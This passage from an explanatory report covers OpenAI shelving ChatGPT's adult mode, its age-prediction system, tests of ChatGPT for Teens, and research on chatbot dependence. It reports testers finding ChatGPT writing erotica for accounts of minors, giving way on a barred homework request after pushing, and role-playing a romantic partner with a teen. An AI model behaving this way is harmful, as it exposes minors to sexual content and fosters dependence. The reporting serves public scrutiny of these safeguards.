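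Unnamed sources gave the Financial Times other reasons. Two people familiar with the matter said some investors could not see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Altman, however, had reportedly suggested that erotic content would help growth and revenue. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* quotes a person who reportedly left over the plan: "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections."

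OpenAI was also cutting back more generally. In the same week it closed Sora, its video-generation app, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed with it. TechSpot describes closing Sora and shelving adult mode as part of a shift away from what the company called "side quests" and towards products for businesses, including a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT with its browser and coding tools. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about its reputation. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

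The research explanation is probably sincere, but it doesn't explain the timing. Hard data were just as scarce in October 2025, when Altman made the promise, and in January, when OpenAI listened to its advisers and carried on. By late March, the company had less appetite for side projects, and its investors may also have been applying pressure. According to heise's summary, investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive, but that claim rests on anonymous accounts. Nearly all the press coverage of OpenAI's internal arguments goes back to two newspapers, The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, so the number of articles repeating a detail adds little to its reliability.

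Whether adult mode comes back depends partly on why OpenAI shelved it. If OpenAI stopped because it lacked evidence, it should wait for that evidence, but if it stopped because the product was a distraction, it could resume whenever its priorities change. The research statement, as quoted by The Next Web, includes no timetable and doesn't specify which findings would be reassuring.

### The position in December 2026

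OpenAI has neither released adult mode nor formally cancelled it. The Financial Times reported in March that people inside the company had discussed scrapping it. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article of 6 September, describes the project as postponed with no launch date and says that the existing limits still apply to users who ask ChatGPT for erotic content. No later report of a launch, a new date or a cancellation seems to have appeared by early December.

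OpenAI did release a stricter product for younger users. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August 2026 the company began moving every account it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the product and found that its guardrails were not working as described.

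## The disputed facts: keeping minors out, and effects on adults

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI can keep minors away from adult material and whether sexual chat with an AI harms the adults who choose it. OpenAI and outside testers have produced a good deal of evidence about minors. There is much less evidence about adults, and very little of it concerns erotica.

### The April 2025 tests

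To keep erotica from teenagers, OpenAI has to recognise their accounts, and the model then has to refuse their requests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a 'bug' that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (April 2025) showed that the model could fail to refuse even when the birthdate on the account was a minor's. Reporters opened several ChatGPT accounts with birthdates indicating ages from 13 to 17, then typed requests such as "talk dirty to me". Within a few more messages, ChatGPT was usually writing sexual stories, and it often asked which kinks or role-play scenarios the user preferred. In one chat, it wrote hundreds of words of erotica before telling the tester that such content was for over-18s.

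OpenAI blamed a bug, said it was deploying a fix, and pointed out that the Model Spec already restricted such content. Under the February text, the same stories would have violated the rules even if the user were an adult. But OpenAI did not explain what the bug was, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had learned the rule badly or a filter had stopped working. Better age checks would not have helped, because ChatGPT already had the birthdates.

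### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

Users can lie about their birthdate, so OpenAI relies on age prediction to catch those who do. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a machine-learning model estimates a user's age from their stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they are active, their patterns of use and the topics they discuss. No single signal is strong evidence of age, since many adults, including parents and teachers, also ask about algebra in the afternoon.

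As planned, OpenAI puts users in the under-18 version when it is unsure of their age, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) extends this to accounts with incomplete information. An adult placed there by mistake can get out through an outside identity-verification service, but a teenager mistaken for an adult has no reason to report the error.

### What a 12 percent error rate would mean

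The system reportedly mistook 12 percent of minors for adults, the only error rate to appear in the press. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, also reports 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, ChatGPT would treat 12 million minors as adults each week.

This is a rough estimate. It treats the 100 million as separate people whose accounts the system has all assessed, and it applies a rate from one stage of development to all of them. It also ignores teenagers who give their real age at sign-up and go straight into the teen version without age prediction. If half of the 100 million do so, and the 12 percent applies only to the other half, the estimate falls to 6 million. But OpenAI may have measured the rate on a group that included honest teenagers, in which case the rate among those who lie would be higher than 12 percent. Most misclassified minors would presumably not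 use their access to read erotica.

OpenAI could reduce the number by classifying more accounts as under 18. A system of this kind typically scores each account on how likely its user is to be under 18, and the company chooses the score above which an account goes into the teen version. A lower cut-off catches more minors, including those who write and behave much like adults, but it also puts more adults in the teen version because their writing and behavior resemble a teenager's.

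Adults greatly outnumber minors on ChatGPT, so a stricter cut-off for treating users as adults could wrongly restrict many more adults than the number of extra minors it keeps out. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, close to what OpenAI claimed in September 2026, of whom 100 million are minors and 900 million are adults. If a stricter cut-off reduced missed minors from 12 to 4 percent and raised the share of adults in the teen version from 5 to 15 percent, it would keep out 8 million more minors and put 90 million more adults in the teen version, about eleven adults for each minor. Apart from the 12 percent, these rates are invented. The misclassified adults could verify their age, but some would rather not give identity documents to a company in order to read erotica.

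Minors' exposure also depends on how OpenAI would control access to adult mode. Altman promised erotica for "verified adults". If that meant everyone had to prove their age first, a wrong prediction would not be enough to let a teenager in, and those who got in would mainly do so with borrowed documents. If adults had to prove their age only when the system doubted it, every minor whom the system confidently took for an adult would get access. The plan OpenAI described in October 2025 is closer to this second arrangement, and much of the worry about the 12 percent figure assumes it.

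### The rules for teenagers and the teen version of ChatGPT

OpenAI added the U18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025. It had first shown them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety ahead of its other goals, pointing them towards offline relationships and help, treating them neither as children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. The model should take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play, explicit content, self-harm, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

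The version of the Model Spec in force in August 2026 is stricter about role-play with teenagers than with adults. The model should not engage in first-person sexual or violent role-play with a teenager, even if nothing in it is graphic or explicit. For example, ChatGPT can write a suggestive story about two strangers on a train for an adult, but it should refuse if a teenager asks it to play one of the strangers.

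OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It uses the same models as the adult version, with a set of prompts, filters and settings on top. A "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

Early tests covered homework. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how a Business Insider reporter posed as a 15-year-old and asked for an 800-word essay. ChatGPT refused at first but complied after a little pushing. OpenAI replied that it was still working on the feature, which had only begun rolling out that day. The ease of getting around the homework rule is a reason to test the rule on sexual content, though OpenAI has much stronger reasons to enforce that one.

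### What Common Sense Media found

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT and in October 2026 rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute takes money from industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, on accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17. They also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Child psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or another source of medical help. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct factual errors. The institute acknowledges in its full assessment that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain every difference.

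Sexual content contributed little to the rating. ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch. It responded less well to crises. On the 201 prompts where the user needed to be directed to help, the share of answers offering any source of help fell from 77 to 74 percent after the launch, and the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. Parents who linked their accounts to more than a dozen new teen accounts got no alerts, even when the "teenager" spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

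ChatGPT's refusals did not cover everything that could encourage romantic attachment. It turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as the partner. It told a user who confessed to a crush that it could not return the feeling, then offered to keep chatting as before. A filter for sexual language would probably miss these exchanges because they contain nothing explicit, yet they are much closer to the dependence that OpenAI's advisers feared than a single explicit paragraph. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one, and that parents would have no way of noticing.

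The worst result for adult mode is a failure of age prediction. Testers posing as young adolescents used the 19-year-olds' accounts for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school coursework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated the age correctly in its reply, but it never moved an account into the teen version or asked for proof of age.

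This is hard to reconcile with a system that catches 88 percent of minors. If there were four such accounts and each were an independent trial, the chance of missing all four would be about one in 5,000. But the accounts were not independent, and the testers were imitating teenagers. Account age is also one of the signals, so the system may need more than a week of history. The test therefore can't provide an error rate, but it does show that a child can tell ChatGPT their age and still keep the adult version for a week, which is long enough to matter if that version offers erotica.

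In April 2025, OpenAI had the right ages for the accounts, but the model still wrote erotica. By the autumn of 2026, the model was refusing sexual role-play on accounts identified as teenagers', but OpenAI was failing to identify some that belonged to teenagers. An adult mode would make these failures more serious, because a teenager mistaken for an adult could then get explicit material that is currently banned for adults too.

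To settle the question, an independent auditor would need a large group of real users whose ages are known, including minors who had signed up as adults. The auditor could then measure how many minors the system missed, how many adults it wrongly restricted and how long each mistake took to correct. The institute complains that OpenAI has not published the data on individual safety features that outsiders would need to check its claims.

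### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI does publish tests of how its models behave with users known to be under 18. The tests appear in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, starting with *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August. The test of sexual content uses difficult examples from real conversations, and the score measures how well the answers follow the standards for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two models released that day, scored 0.984, compared with 0.888 for the original version of GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.962 for the version updated in June.

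If the score is a share of acceptable answers, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 1.6% of hard cases. OpenAI chooses cases that its models find difficult and warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use, so the figure does not show how often teenagers get sexual content. OpenAI also runs its disallowed-content tests without the separate filters that protect users of the live product. The August results may also be hard to compare with later ones, because OpenAI may have changed what counts as a good answer. The August card lists them under "disallowed content", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, has a section on "safe completions" for users under 18.

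OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model, applies the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. None of these scores measures how accurately the system predicts a user's age, so even a perfect score would not protect a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult.

The August card also reports that, for users in general, GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly worse than its predecessor at withholding disallowed sexual content, scoring 0.914 against 0.970. OpenAI responded by adding an extra filter "intended to prevent graphic erotic content from reaching users", so it was still adding barriers to erotica for adults five months after it shelved adult mode.

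OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes further child-safety measures released on 16 November 2026. They include a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, guidance for developers and support for police investigators. The detection tool is an image classifier, according to its model card (OpenAI, 2026). These measures target people who abuse children or share images of abuse. They support the absolute ban on sexual content involving minors, but they do not help ChatGPT tell a teenager from an adult, and an image classifier is of little use in a text-only adult mode.

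### What the trial of ordinary chatbot use found

The best experiment on chatbots and dependence comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each pairing a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or a free choice of topic). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or gets in the way of daily life.

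From this trial, critics of chatbots usually cite the finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonely, lonely people may have had more reason to use it, or a third factor such as unemployment could have caused both.

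The comparisons between the nine groups are better evidence of cause, but their results are less dramatic. Voice seemed to protect people slightly from loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose freely, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. This is evidence against the assumption that more intimate talk must produce more dependence. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

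### How far the findings reach erotica

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2025) that erotic content falls under emotional engagement with AI models. If she is right, the trial is relevant, but applying its results to erotica requires a lot of extrapolation. The researchers did not assign anyone to sexual conversations, and many participants spent only a few minutes a day on the task. The trial also lasted only four weeks, and an attachment might take months to form.

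People use erotica in quite different ways. Asking for one explicit story and closing the window is similar to reading a book, while returning every night to the same affectionate character is closer to a relationship. Research on companionship and dependence is more relevant to the second use, which OpenAI's plan for lewd conversations would have allowed even if many customers only wanted the first.

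Studies of romantic chatbots are more directly relevant but provide weaker evidence about cause. *Artificial connections* (Willoughby et al., 2025) surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults and found that those who used romantic AI tended to report more depression and less satisfaction with life. A survey at one point in time cannot show which came first. Someone who is depressed after a divorce may turn to a chatbot for company, and the chatbot may then ease the depression, worsen it or have no effect.

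Replika, a companion app, provided something closer to an experiment when it removed erotic role-play in February 2023. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that many users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the loss. This is good evidence that people form strong attachments to chatbots they have sexual conversations with, but it doesn't show that the attachment had been bad for them. If anything, the visible harm came from removing the feature, so OpenAI could hurt people by launching an adult mode and then withdrawing it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, also by De Freitas and colleagues, reports separate experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, though the relief was short-term and the conversations were not erotic.

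OpenAI's own tests do not supply the missing evidence. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, included benchmarks for emotional reliance, and OpenAI has since tested its models in long conversations with simulated users. In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 for emotional reliance, down from 0.989 for its predecessor, which OpenAI did not count as a significant decline. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. It can show that a model encourages dependence, but not whether people become lonely, because the users are simulated.

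A useful trial would recruit verified adults who already want erotic chat, give half of them access at once and make the others wait six months. Since both groups wanted it, the kind of person who asks for erotic chat could not explain a difference between them. The researchers would need to measure loneliness, compulsive use and real relationships, and to recruit enough isolated people to study them separately, because an average could hide serious harm to a small group. OpenAI could build such a trial into a limited launch, although that would expose some people to the risk in order to measure it. When it shelved adult mode, the company said it wanted long-term research first. Independent researchers could do some of that research on existing companion apps, if the owners let them vary the sexual features at random.
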